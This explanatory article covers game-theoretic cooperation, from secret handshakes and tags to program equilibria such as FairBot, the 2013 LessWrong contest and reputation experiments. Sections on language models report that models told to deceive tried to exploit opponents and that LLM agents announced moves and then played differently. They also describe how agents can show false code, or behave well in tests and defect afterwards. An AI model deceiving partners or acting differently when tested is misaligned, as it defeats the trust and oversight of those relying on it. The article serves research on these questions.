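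Slany and Kienreich's formulas help explain the difference. A group of equals whose members cooperate with each other and defect against outsiders outscores ordinary reciprocators only if it makes up more than half of the population. Training in populations that were half candidates and half opponents therefore favoured the development of codes.

The third machine developed no code. It trained with 1 percent noise and the other two trained with none. But it also had fewer states and a smaller population, so the comparison cannot show that noise was responsible. Knight and colleagues suspect the codes may be fragile, but did not test how well they work with noise.

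### Outsiders that use the code

Anyone who knows an opening code can play it. Arthur Robson set out the evolutionary consequences in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990), which introduced the idea of a secret handshake. Suppose everyone in a population defects, and a few mutants appear that can send and recognise a new signal. They cooperate with anyone who sends it and defect against everyone else. The mutants earn 1 point against the natives, as the natives do against each other, but 3 points among themselves, so they spread.

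Another mutant can then send the signal and defect. It earns 5 points from each player it deceives, so it spreads, and the population returns to defection. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the handshake can start cooperation but not sustain it. The handshake has a more lasting effect in games where each player does best to cooperate with a cooperator, because a player then gains nothing by sending a false signal.

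Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Axelrod proposed in 2001 that visible marks, or tags, could support cooperation even among agents with no memory of each other. Each agent in their model has a tolerance and a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1. When an agent meets another whose tag differs from its own by no more than its tolerance, it gives up a little of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Agents that do well leave more copies, occasionally with a changed tag or tolerance. Helping became common in the model, but it periodically collapsed when less tolerant agents spread through a generous group.

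Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected that the model required agents with identical tags to cooperate. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so an agent always helped others whose tag exactly matched its own. This excluded impostors that carry a group's tag but refuse to help its members. The objection is serious because a tag would attract such impostors. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents to refuse, cooperation broke down.

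An impostor gains most from a team whose ordinary members give up points to a leader. An outsider that played the Southampton leader's code in the noisy league of 2005 and then defected could have earned about 4.4 points a round from each ordinary member. A tit-for-tat player earns about 1.2 from a constant defector at that noise level. With 19 ordinary members in a field of 165, the difference would have added roughly 65 points to the outsider's average per match. Tit for tat averaged 388 points in that league and the winner 434, so an outsider that otherwise scored like tit for tat could have won if the members had not noticed the deception and the opening had lost it few points against other programs.

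Rogers and colleagues guarded against impostors partly by giving the leader its own code. An outsider that copies an ordinary member's opening can get cooperation, but the member starts defecting if the outsider does not cooperate too. Only an outsider that knows the leader's code can exploit a member without triggering this response. The researchers considered this unlikely because each pair of programs met only once, which gave an outsider little chance to discover the code. That protection would be weaker if the same programs kept meeting, or if an outsider could watch other matches.

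Slany and Kienreich made their helpers check for the signal repeatedly during the match. The Godfather cooperates once at agreed times, then uses its next two moves to signal whether the Hitman should wait 8, 15, 19 or 26 rounds before the next check. The Hitman stops cooperating for good if its opponent defects when it should cooperate, or cooperates when it should defect. This makes it hard for an unrelated program to keep passing as the Godfather by luck, but a program that follows the same procedure would still pass, and Slany and Kienreich printed the source code of both programs in their paper.

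## Agents that can read each other's programs

An impostor can copy the opening moves a team uses to recognize its members because its partner sees only its moves, not its program. If each program could read the other's source code first, it could work out how the other would respond to it. Players would then not need repeated rounds to benefit from cooperating, so most research on readable programs uses a single round.

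In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program takes the other's source code as input and returns a move, and the players receive the usual payoffs. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could earn more by changing only their own program.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

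The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Several researchers came up with this idea independently from the 1980s onwards. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Two CliqueBots earn 3 points each. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1 point. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

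Programs that compare texts can also support unequal bargains. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates a theorem by Tennenholtz that some program equilibrium achieves any pair of average payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least what the other cannot stop it from earning. In this game, that minimum is 1 point. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other defects half the time, giving them averages of 1.5 and 4 points. If each program defects whenever the other's text differs from the agreed one, the exploited player still cannot gain by switching programs.

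CliqueBot is safe from impostors, because a program with the same text behaves the same way. But it rejects almost every program that would make a good partner. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as an edited comment, is enough to make two such programs defect against each other. Two people who had the same idea would almost certainly write it differently. CliqueBot could carry a list of acceptable programs, but its author would have to know all of them in advance.

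### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could determine whether another was worth cooperating with. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If its rules of proof lead only to true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

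It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose that a proof of it exists.
2. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate itself.
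3. So if the statement is provable, it is true. Anyone can prove this much by reading the two programs.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
5. A proof that both FairBots cooperate therefore exists, both of them find it, and they cooperate.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

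CupodBot reverses FairBot's default move: it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other if their search is long enough, even though its default sounds more trusting. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs of this kind also swaps their moves. Since two FairBots cooperate, two CupodBots must defect. The same result settled an open problem by showing that when FairBot plays CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

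No program can implement FairBot exactly as described, because no procedure can decide in every case whether a proof exists. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits Andrew Critch with a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed length. This version still cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough, though Barasz and colleagues warn that the search might take impractically long.

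No opponent can exploit FairBot, but it doesn't always score as much as it could. It earns 3 points against a program that always cooperates, when defecting would have earned 5. It also defects against a partner that is willing to cooperate if it cannot prove anything about that partner's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues consider this a serious practical problem, since it may be impossible to prove how a large neural network will respond.

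PrudentBot, also by Barasz and colleagues, corrects the first fault by adding a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a constant defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both tests, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. The second test needs a slightly stronger proof system, because PrudentBot can prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector only by proving that FairBot's search will fail. This requires the extra assumption that the rules of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction.

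Barasz and colleagues use the example of a person with a cold to show that some unconditional cooperators are owed nothing in return. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, so it technically counts as an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. The example does not show that exploiting such cooperators always gives the best result. An opponent could be written to cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with constant defectors, and PrudentBot would lose that cooperation because it defects against them. For any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one, so no program is best against every opponent.

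### Programs that run each other

A program can also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever returns a move.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. Each earlier run copies that move, so both programs cooperate every time. If ε is 5 percent, the chain of simulations averages 20 program runs.

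Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round. Generous tit for tat is an even closer match, because the program also sometimes cooperates with a defector. The upper limit on ε is 1/3, the same as the limit on generous tit for tat's rate of forgiveness. Oesterheld's later paper gives a limit of 2/3 because it uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5.

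The table compares the four designs. It assumes that proof searches are long enough to succeed and that simulations have time to finish.

| Program | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
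| Oesterheld's simulator | cooperates | cooperates | defects, except with probability ε |

Simulation works even if the other program is too complicated to analyse, but that program has to finish running. It must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real match, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match.

Simulation is harder with more players. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both of the others starts up to two new simulations, each of which may start two more. If ε is below 1/2, the number of simulations grows on average and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the depth of the simulations in advance. They also proved that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve every outcome that comparing texts can.

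Oesterheld proved in 2022 that the more tolerant designs (FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulator) also cooperate in any pairing, provided PrudentBot tolerates the simulator's small chance of cooperating with a defector. Pairing any of the three with CliqueBot leads to mutual defection.

### The LessWrong contest of 2013

In 2013, members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, held a one-round tournament in which programs could read each other's source code. Each entrant could submit one program, written in the programming language Scheme. Every program played every other program once, but not its own copy, and had ten seconds to return a move. A program that ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had defected. The winner received half a bitcoin.

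*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three chose at random without looking at the other program's code. A reader then ran the same programs another 100 times, which changed the rankings considerably.

| Entrant | What the program did | Contest score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| rpglover64 | defected at random, half the time | 38 | 32.0 |
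| THE BLACK KNIGHT | defected at random, half the time | 36 | 32.5 |
| selbram | simulated the other program, but defected every time in the contest | 34 | 36.2 |
| Quinn | cooperated with constant cooperators; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| Three entrants | always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

Sy's win owed a lot to luck. Readers worked out in the comments on *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* that her program cooperated only once in its twenty matches. It had a 20 percent chance of cooperating in each match, so it would cooperate at most once in about 7 percent of contests. Random play looks less impressive in the reruns, but the field looks no more cooperative, since the two programs with the highest averages defected against nearly everyone.

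The theory shows that suitable programs can cooperate, but the contest did little to bring such programs together. At least six of the 21 entries ignored the other program's code, and defecting is the best reply to a program whose move does not depend on one's own. Selbram had expected many more programs that copied the simulated move, and therefore more cooperation. The rules also gave no points for cooperating with a copy and forbade entrants to share code, which removed the conditions CliqueBot needs. One reader complained that offering a single prize made entrants try to outscore everyone else.

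Reading code well was also hard. One entrant cut back his program at the last minute because of compatibility bugs. The last-place program searched its opponent's code for words such as "eval", the command for running another program. This test would have led it to cooperate with a constant defector. Quinn's nine-second delay was meant to make opponents run out of time if they simulated his program more than once. Some of the more elaborate entries were written to trick other elaborate entries, which sometimes stopped them from exploiting the simple ones.

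### Language models that write and read programs

Language models can now do much of what those entrants failed to do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models could understand strategies from their code. They gave the models 239 programs from the Axelrod-Python library and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when they hid the programs' names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes on programs that chose some moves at random.

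This task is easier than FairBot's, which requires working out what a program would do against a partner that is reading it in turn. A constant cooperator never reacts, so the model only has to work out whether the program will defect unprovoked.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each program received its opponent's code and then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model then saw the other's program and the results and wrote a new version, until it had written ten. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some models only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

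The models told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not score much better than them. Those told to avoid deception lost a moderate number of points to the other two types. The programs read each other's code most in the first version. Later programs were simpler and relied on the moves played so far, often as variants of tit for tat. The models still adapted to their opponents between versions, so they were still paying attention to the code, but they no longer wrote programs that analysed it during play.

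The ten-round matches probably explain much of this. Tit for tat can punish a defection in the next round without reading the opponent's code, so the programs had little need for proofs or simulations. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether language models would cooperate in a single round, where reading the code is the only protection. Even ten rounds did not guarantee cooperation. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate evolution, a population of the models told to avoid deception was stable, but so was a population of those told to deceive.

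*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies. This could work where a proof is infeasible, but a model can misinterpret a program, so the method lacks the guarantee that makes FairBot safe.

### When the code shown is not the code that runs

All these programs depend on an honest exchange of code. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial features of their setup. In the LessWrong contest, the organiser collected the programs, gave each one its opponent's code and ran them, so no entrant could show one program and run another. Agents that meet without an organiser don't have this protection.

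Suppose a player shows its partner FairBot's code but actually runs a program that always defects. The partner, a real FairBot, finds a valid proof that the program it was shown will cooperate, so it cooperates and earns nothing. The player has lied about its identity, and the partner can't detect the lie with a longer proof search or more simulations, because it would still be analyzing the wrong program.

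If nobody can detect false copies, the players face the original dilemma again. Two real FairBots earn 3 points each, and two false ones earn 1 each. When a false one meets a real one, the false one earns 5 and the real one earns 0. These are the payoffs for cooperating and defecting in a single round, so a player does better by showing a false copy, whatever the other player shows. Duclaux and colleagues proved more generally that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, programs that do not randomise can reach only the equilibria of the original game.

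Testing an agent instead of reading its code has a similar weakness. Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent that can tell a test from a real interaction can behave well in the test and defect afterwards.

Partial information can still help if it is tied to what the agent will actually do. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only probabilities for which program they faced. One version of FairBot adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove will cooperate, and cooperates if the total is high enough. In their simulations, more accurate information increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that evolved. Unlike the original FairBot, this version can be exploited, because its opponent may be one of the less likely programs.

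## Lying about one's own past moves

A player can mislead its partner about its past moves, as well as about its future moves by showing false code. If a player using tit for tat can't see its partner's last move, it has to ask, and a partner that defected can claim to have cooperated. The player could detect the lie from its own score, so the lie works only if the player learns its score late or not at all, or if the defection was against someone else.

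### Copying reports instead of moves

Suppose that two tit-for-tat players copy the move their partner reports, and that each player tells the truth with probability p, whatever it did. If a player cooperates with probability x in one round, its partner hears a report of cooperation, and so cooperates in the next round, with probability

x′ = px + (1 − p)(1 − x).

The first term covers cooperation that the player reports truthfully, and the second covers defections that it reports as cooperation. (The formula and the conclusions drawn from it are simple arithmetic, not published findings.)

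Each round multiplies the distance between x and 1/2 by 2p − 1. If p is 0.95, cooperation starts at 100 percent and falls to 95 percent in the second round, 67 percent in the eleventh and 56 percent in the twenty-first. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, cooperation tends to 50 percent and the players' average score tends to 2.25 points a round. Lying in this way about 5 percent of one's moves therefore does the same damage as noise that makes one's partner misperceive 5 percent of them.

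Many of these lies hurt the liar, because a player that cooperates and then claims to have defected invites retaliation and gains nothing. A liar trying to maximize its score would lie only after defecting. If it hides a defection with probability g, its partner plays exactly like generous tit for tat. Two players who lie in this way return to cooperation after an accidental defection.

The player that benefits from forgiveness now decides how much it gets. Generous tit for tat has to keep g at 1/3 or below to deter deliberate defection, but a liar can set it at 1. The liar can defect in every round, always claim to have cooperated, and earn 5 points a round while a partner that believes it earns nothing.

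### When the partner sometimes learns the truth

Suppose a player recognises its partner with probability q and, despite a false report, learns the partner's true move before its next choice with probability v. Tit for tat needs both to retaliate against a lying defector, so it retaliates with probability qv instead of q, and the earlier conditions for imperfect recognition change only by the factor v. Again by simple arithmetic, constant defection with lying does no better than cooperation if wqv is at least 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation, and lying only about the defections, does no better if wqv is at least 2/3.

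The table gives expected totals against tit for tat when q is 0.9 and w is 0.99654, the value Axelrod announced for his second tournament.

| Detection probability v | wqv | Steady cooperation | Constant defection with lying | Alternation with lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 867 | 408 | 767 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 867 | 719 | 884 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 867 | 927 | 962 |
| 0 | 0 | 867 | 1,445 | 1,157 |

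In a match that lasts 289 rounds on average, a player that recognises its partner 90 percent of the time and catches 70 percent of lies deters constant defection. But a partner that defects every other round and lies about it still scores 17 points more than a cooperator. To deter that partner as well, the player would have to catch about 74 percent of the lies.

Longer matches do not solve this problem. Since w cannot exceed 1, qv has to be at least 2/3 however long the match lasts.

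A harsher response can make up for poor detection. If a player always recognises its partner and defects for the rest of the match once it catches a lie, it needs to catch only about one lie in 288 at this value of w. But it must then very rarely doubt an honest report, because if it wrongly disbelieves one truthful claim of cooperation in a hundred, cooperation lasts only about a hundred rounds on average. The probability v does not account for these false alarms, so a real lie-detection system would also need a measure of how often they occur.

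### Lies about accidents

When moves can flip by accident, a player who sees its partner defect may not know whether the partner meant to, so the partner can lie about it. In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016) tested how people use this opportunity. Their 312 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham. Each match had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, and each chosen move had a 1/8 chance of flipping to its opposite.

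In half of the sessions, participants also had to send a message with each move, either "I chose A" (cooperation) or "I chose B" (defection). The partner saw the message and the move that took effect, but not the choice behind it. A participant who had defected on purpose could therefore send "I chose A" and blame the noise. This excuse is often true when the sender usually cooperates. At this error rate, 56 percent of defections are accidents for a player who chooses cooperation nine times out of ten, compared with 12.5 percent for a player who chooses it half the time.

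A player who cooperated gave up some payoff, and the partner received either 1.5 or 2 times that amount. The table shows how often participants chose to cooperate.

| Return to cooperation | Messages | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (2) | no | 47% | 33% |
| High (2) | yes | 60% | 44% |
| Low (1.5) | no | 39% | 25% |
| Low (1.5) | yes | 28% | 21% |

Messages helped when the return was high. When it was low, they did harm, if anything, and participants lied more often. Arechar and colleagues tentatively suggest that players in the high-return game had a selfish reason to keep cooperating, which made their excuses believable. In the low-return game, a simple rule such as grim trigger could not have sustained cooperation at this error rate, so they suggest that claims to have meant well were unconvincing and may have made players more suspicious.

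The published version of the study, *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), reports that most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. Participants also became more likely to admit a defection as a match went on. All these messages concerned a choice the player had already made, whereas the language-model agents in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) announced upcoming moves and then played differently.

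### A model in which truthfulness evolves

The arithmetic takes the rate of lying as given, but the biologist Gregg Hartvigsen simulated its evolution in a preprint, *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (2026). The model places 1,600 players on a 40-by-40 grid whose opposite edges join, so every player has four neighbours. Each player is by default either a cooperator or a defector and has its own probability of telling the truth about its last move.

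In each time step, every player plays each of its four neighbours twice, once as the "target" and once as the opponent, for eight plays in all. The target asks what the opponent did last and copies the reported move, whether or not the report is true. Each square then goes to one of its four neighbours, with higher scorers more likely to take it, and inherits that neighbour's default move and probability of telling the truth. In the runs with evolution, this probability has a 10 percent chance of moving up or down by 0.05. The default move never mutates.

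Hartvigsen started with all cooperators, all defectors or a random mixture, and tried 41 starting values of the truth probability between 0 and 1. He ran each combination three times, for 1,000 steps. The table shows where the populations ended up when truthfulness could evolve. The last row is a comparison in which players ignored each other's reports and played their default.

| Starting population | Final population | Score for eight plays |
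|---|---|---|
| All cooperators | truthful cooperators | 24 |
| All defectors | lying defectors | 20 |
| Mixed, truth probability 0.75 | truthful cooperators | 24 |
| Mixed, truth probability 0.65 | lying defectors | 20 |
| Mixed, no reports | defectors | 8 |

When he gave the players in a mixed population random probabilities of telling the truth, averaging 0.5, lying defectors again took over. Of the factors he tested, the least important was whether players met their neighbours or partners from anywhere on the grid.

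The score of 20 is surprisingly high for a population of defectors, who would earn 8 by defecting against each other throughout. Hartvigsen explains that each lying defector gets its four neighbours to cooperate and earns 5 points from each. When its neighbours lie to it, it believes them, cooperates and earns nothing. The defectors therefore cooperate in half of their plays, and average 2.5 points a play by taking turns exploiting each other.

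They can keep doing this only because everyone keeps believing reports that are nearly always false. The probability of detecting a lie is zero, and a player cannot learn from having just been deceived. Other models of lying let the listener choose whether to believe a message. In *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019), one player sends another a message about the roll of a die, and a receiver who disbelieves it picks one of the other five numbers at random. If Hartvigsen's players could disbelieve reports, reports that were always false would be as useful as true ones, because players could reverse them.

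### Where the threshold comes from

The preprint's rules do not specify the opponent's move. The score of 20 is consistent with the opponent playing its default and also lying or telling the truth about it. On this reading, a short calculation (again not a published finding) reproduces the threshold between 0.65 and 0.75.

As the target, a cooperator and a defector earn the same from any given neighbour, because both copy the same report. Their earnings differ only when they are the opponent. A cooperator then earns 3 points if it tells the truth and nothing if it lies, because the lie makes the target defect. If it tells the truth with probability p, it averages 3p. A defector earns 1 point if it tells the truth and 5 if it lies, so it averages 5 − 4p. Cooperators therefore do better if 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, which requires p to be above 5/7, or about 0.71.

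The same two formulas show that a cooperator earns more the more often it tells the truth, and a defector earns more the more often it lies. Selection therefore pushes truthfulness, p, towards 1 once cooperators have taken over and towards 0 once defectors have.

The threshold depends on the payoffs, not on the number of neighbours. If T were 4 instead of 5, it would be 2/3. Hartvigsen instead attributes the threshold to cooperators presenting themselves truthfully to a majority of their neighbours.

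This casts doubt on his practical suggestion that anyone who wants global cooperation might hope that no more than 25 percent of the population lies. In the mixed runs, cooperators and defectors began by lying equally often. If a quarter of the players were instead defectors who always lied and the rest were cooperators who never did, the average truth probability would also be 0.75. But the liars would spread, because they would earn 5 points against a cooperator, while another cooperator would earn only 3.

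### Whether a lying defector can invade

The preprint is inconsistent about whether one lying defector can take over a group of truthful cooperators. According to its results section, a lying defector can invade any community and would take over this one. The discussion says that tests found such an invasion impossible, but later says that one or a few lying defectors could bring down a cooperative republic.

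Hartvigsen measures invasion by dividing the invader's score by the sum of its score and one native neighbour's. He counts a result of at least 0.5 as a successful invasion. The table shows two cases recomputed from his equation. The last column applies his replacement rule, with the chance of winning a square taken as proportional to score.

| Invader and population | Invader's score | Neighbour's score | Ratio | Chance of taking a given neighbouring square |
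|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying defector among truthful cooperators | 32 | 21 | 0.60 | 31% |
| Lying defector among truthful defectors | 24 | 7 | 0.77 | 50% |

In the first case, the invader earns 3 points from each of its four neighbours when it is the target and 5 when it is the opponent. Each neighbour earns 3 points in seven of its plays and nothing in the play where the invader deceives it.

The ratio that Hartvigsen calls a probability of replacement compares only two scores, although three other natives also compete for each square next to the invader. Those natives have not met the invader, so they score 24 each among cooperators and 8 each among defectors. An invader with no advantage would have a 25 percent chance of taking each of these squares. The invader's own square always goes to a native, because only neighbours can take over a square. A lying defector among truthful cooperators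 therefore leaves an average of 1.23 copies after one step, with a 23 percent chance of leaving none.

The invader does better on both measures and keeps its advantage as it spreads, because as the opponent it always earns 5 points, while a truthful cooperator earns 3. Under the stated rules, the claim that truthful cooperators resist invasion therefore looks wrong.

Mixed populations that started at 0.75 probably ended in truthful cooperation because their defectors died out before small mutations could turn them into habitual liars. These defectors began by telling the truth three times out of four, and at that rate they earned less than the cooperators. Once they were gone, no new defectors could appear, because the default move never mutates. The runs therefore show only that truthful cooperators resist small changes in truthfulness, which is a much weaker kind of stability.

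The written rule for lying also appears to be backwards. It has a player report the opposite of its last move when a random number is at or below its truth probability, so a player with a truth probability of 0.9 would lie nine times out of ten. The results make sense only if the rule is reversed, which suggests that the mistake is in the description and not in the program. With that correction, the threshold is credible, because simple arithmetic gives the same result. Resolving the conflicting claims about invasion would require running the model again.

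### Paying for a better record

Hartvigsen's players pay nothing to lie. In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure with Unreliable Reputation*, Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016) tested what people would do when they were charged for lying. In Lausanne, 140 students played in groups of twenty. Each player began with links to four others and chose one move per round to play against everyone they were linked to. Mutual cooperation earned each player 7 points per link, and defecting against a cooperator earned 10. A cooperator whose partner defected earned nothing, as did both players when both defected.

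Each participant had a cooperation index, the number of times they had cooperated in their last five moves. Neighbours had no names, so participants couldn't recognise each other between rounds and knew only a partner's index. After choosing a move, participants could cut a link or offer one to a randomly chosen stranger. They played 30 rounds, but knew only that there would be between 20 and 50.

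Sixty participants played with true indices. The other eighty could buy a higher index at 4 points per unit, and each purchase lasted one round. Everyone in these groups knew that an index might be false, but not which ones were. Antonioni and colleagues had tried a price of 9 points in a preliminary session, and very few people paid it.

Fake indices hardly changed overall cooperation. In both conditions, about 60 percent of participants cooperated at the start and about 50 percent at the end. But the people who could buy a reputation split into two types. About 60 percent of them, whom Antonioni and colleagues called "reliables", bought less than half a unit per round on average. The rest, the "cheaters", cooperated less and bought enough to show an index of about 3. That was high enough to keep their neighbours from cutting links, and a higher index would have cost more.

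Cheaters earned more than reliables even after paying for their reputations. They earned about as much as people in the groups with true indices, so the honest participants bore the loss. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone earns the same, was 0.271 with true indices and 0.370 with fake ones.

The points deducted for inflating the index help explain why moderate cheating was profitable. A participant who cooperated in two rounds out of five had a true index of 2 and could show a 3 for 4 points a round. With four cooperating neighbours, defecting earned 12 points more than cooperating, an average gain of 7.2 points a round for someone who defected three times out of five. Someone who always defected had to add three units to show a 3, and the 12-point deduction would have cancelled the whole gain.

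However, the gain from defecting rose with the number of neighbours, while the price did not. *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment* (Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of the experiment in which almost every player was soon linked to every other, and reports a very similar trend among the participants. With ten cooperating neighbours, a player gained 30 points a round by defecting, and an index of 3 still cost at most 12 points. A fee per partner would have made cheating less attractive.

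The evidence that overall cooperation survived is weaker than the evidence about who gained. The experiment had only three groups with true indices and four with fake ones, and each group played twice. With so few groups, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate fall in cooperation. Total earnings were lower with fake indices, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers counted a group's two sessions as independent observations.

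Another network experiment, *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic networks* (2022), found that uncertainty about reputations did lower cooperation, because it made participants more lenient about whom they kept as partners. Cooperators then found it harder to cluster together and shun defectors. The results may differ because reputations in the Lausanne experiment were already vague. Even a true index hid the order of a partner's moves, so a participant could not tell whether someone with a 3 had just started cooperating or just stopped. False indices may therefore have added little uncertainty.

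In Lozano and colleagues' simulation, the pattern lasted in larger groups, with 500 agents over 100 rounds. But they had copied the agents' habits from the experiment and fixed the share of cheaters at one half, and the agents did not respond to their earnings. The simulation therefore cannot show whether honest people would start cheating once they saw that it was profitable, which is the main reason to worry about a longer game.

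### Erasing bad moves

A player may also be able to erase a defection from its record but not invent cooperation. Restaurants, for example, sometimes bribe customers to delete bad reviews. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, analysed this case in a large population whose members keep meeting new partners. After each round, a player decides whether to keep or erase the signal its move produced. Its next partner sees the remaining signals, but not how many rounds the player has played.

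Pei proved that players who stay long enough almost always defect, however patient they are. One might expect longer stays to make cooperation easier, since players who stay longer have more to lose.

The proof starts from the fact that a player can always keep its present record by erasing the latest entry. Others can therefore reward the player but cannot punish it by making its prospects worse, so each act of cooperation has to improve those prospects noticeably. The prospects have an upper limit, and a player that has reached it has no reason to cooperate again. If players stay for a very long time, either they seldom cooperate before reaching the limit or most of them have already reached it and are defecting.

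Some cooperation can survive if players stay for a moderate time and give up more by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector. The standard payoffs meet the second condition, since a player gives up 2 points in the first case and 1 in the second. In Pei's example, juniors are players who have not yet cooperated, and seniors are those who have cooperated at least once. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, while seniors defect against everyone. Juniors accept this because cooperating makes them seniors. If players stay too long, seniors come to outnumber juniors, and there are too few juniors to exploit for becoming a senior to make up for the points lost by cooperating.

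Friedman and Resnick's players could escape the bad entries in their record only by giving up the good ones as well, and established players in that model still cooperated with each other. Erasing single entries harms cooperation more because a player can keep the good ones, but it works only if partners cannot tell that entries are missing. Pei's example is the review site Yelp, which shows how many ratings a restaurant has received but not how many people have eaten there. If a record also gave the total number of past interactions, a partner could count the missing entries and treat each one as a defection.

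## Lying about other agents

A player that lies about other players' records, rather than just erasing its own defections, can get an honest player punished or protect one that cheats.

### Image scoring and standing

Under indirect reciprocity, agents decide whether to help another agent based on how it has treated others. They often learn about that treatment only from what those others say. Indirect reciprocity makes cooperation possible even between agents that never meet twice.

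Researchers often study this in a helping game. One player can give up a small amount, say 1 point, to give another player a larger amount, say 3 points, and the recipient makes no choice. In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund proposed a rule for such games called image scoring. Each player has a public score that rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses, and players help only those whose score is high enough.

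Image scoring treats all refusals alike, but under a standing rule, a player loses good standing by refusing someone in good standing and not by refusing someone in bad standing. This extends the idea behind contrite tit for tat to how players treat third parties.

In the example below, every player starts with a score of 0 and in good standing. Under image scoring, players help anyone whose score is 0 or higher.

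| Event | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Dan refuses Ann for no reason | Dan's score falls to −1 | Dan loses good standing |
| Dan asks Ben for help, and Ben refuses | Ben's score falls to −1 | Ben keeps good standing |
| Ben asks Cara for help | Cara refuses, and her score falls to −1 | Cara helps |
| Cara asks Eve for help | Eve refuses | Eve helps |

Under image scoring, Cara punishes Ben for having punished Dan, and Eve then punishes Cara. Ben can foresee that he would lose 1 point by helping Dan, but that by refusing he would lose the 3 points he would have received from Cara. A self-interested Ben therefore helps Dan, and if everyone reasons in the same way, nobody punishes Dan for refusing Ann.

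*Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) cites an image-scoring experiment by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels. People cooperated more when they learned both their partner's last action and the action of that partner's previous partner. A player needs the second piece of information to judge whether a refusal to cooperate was justified.

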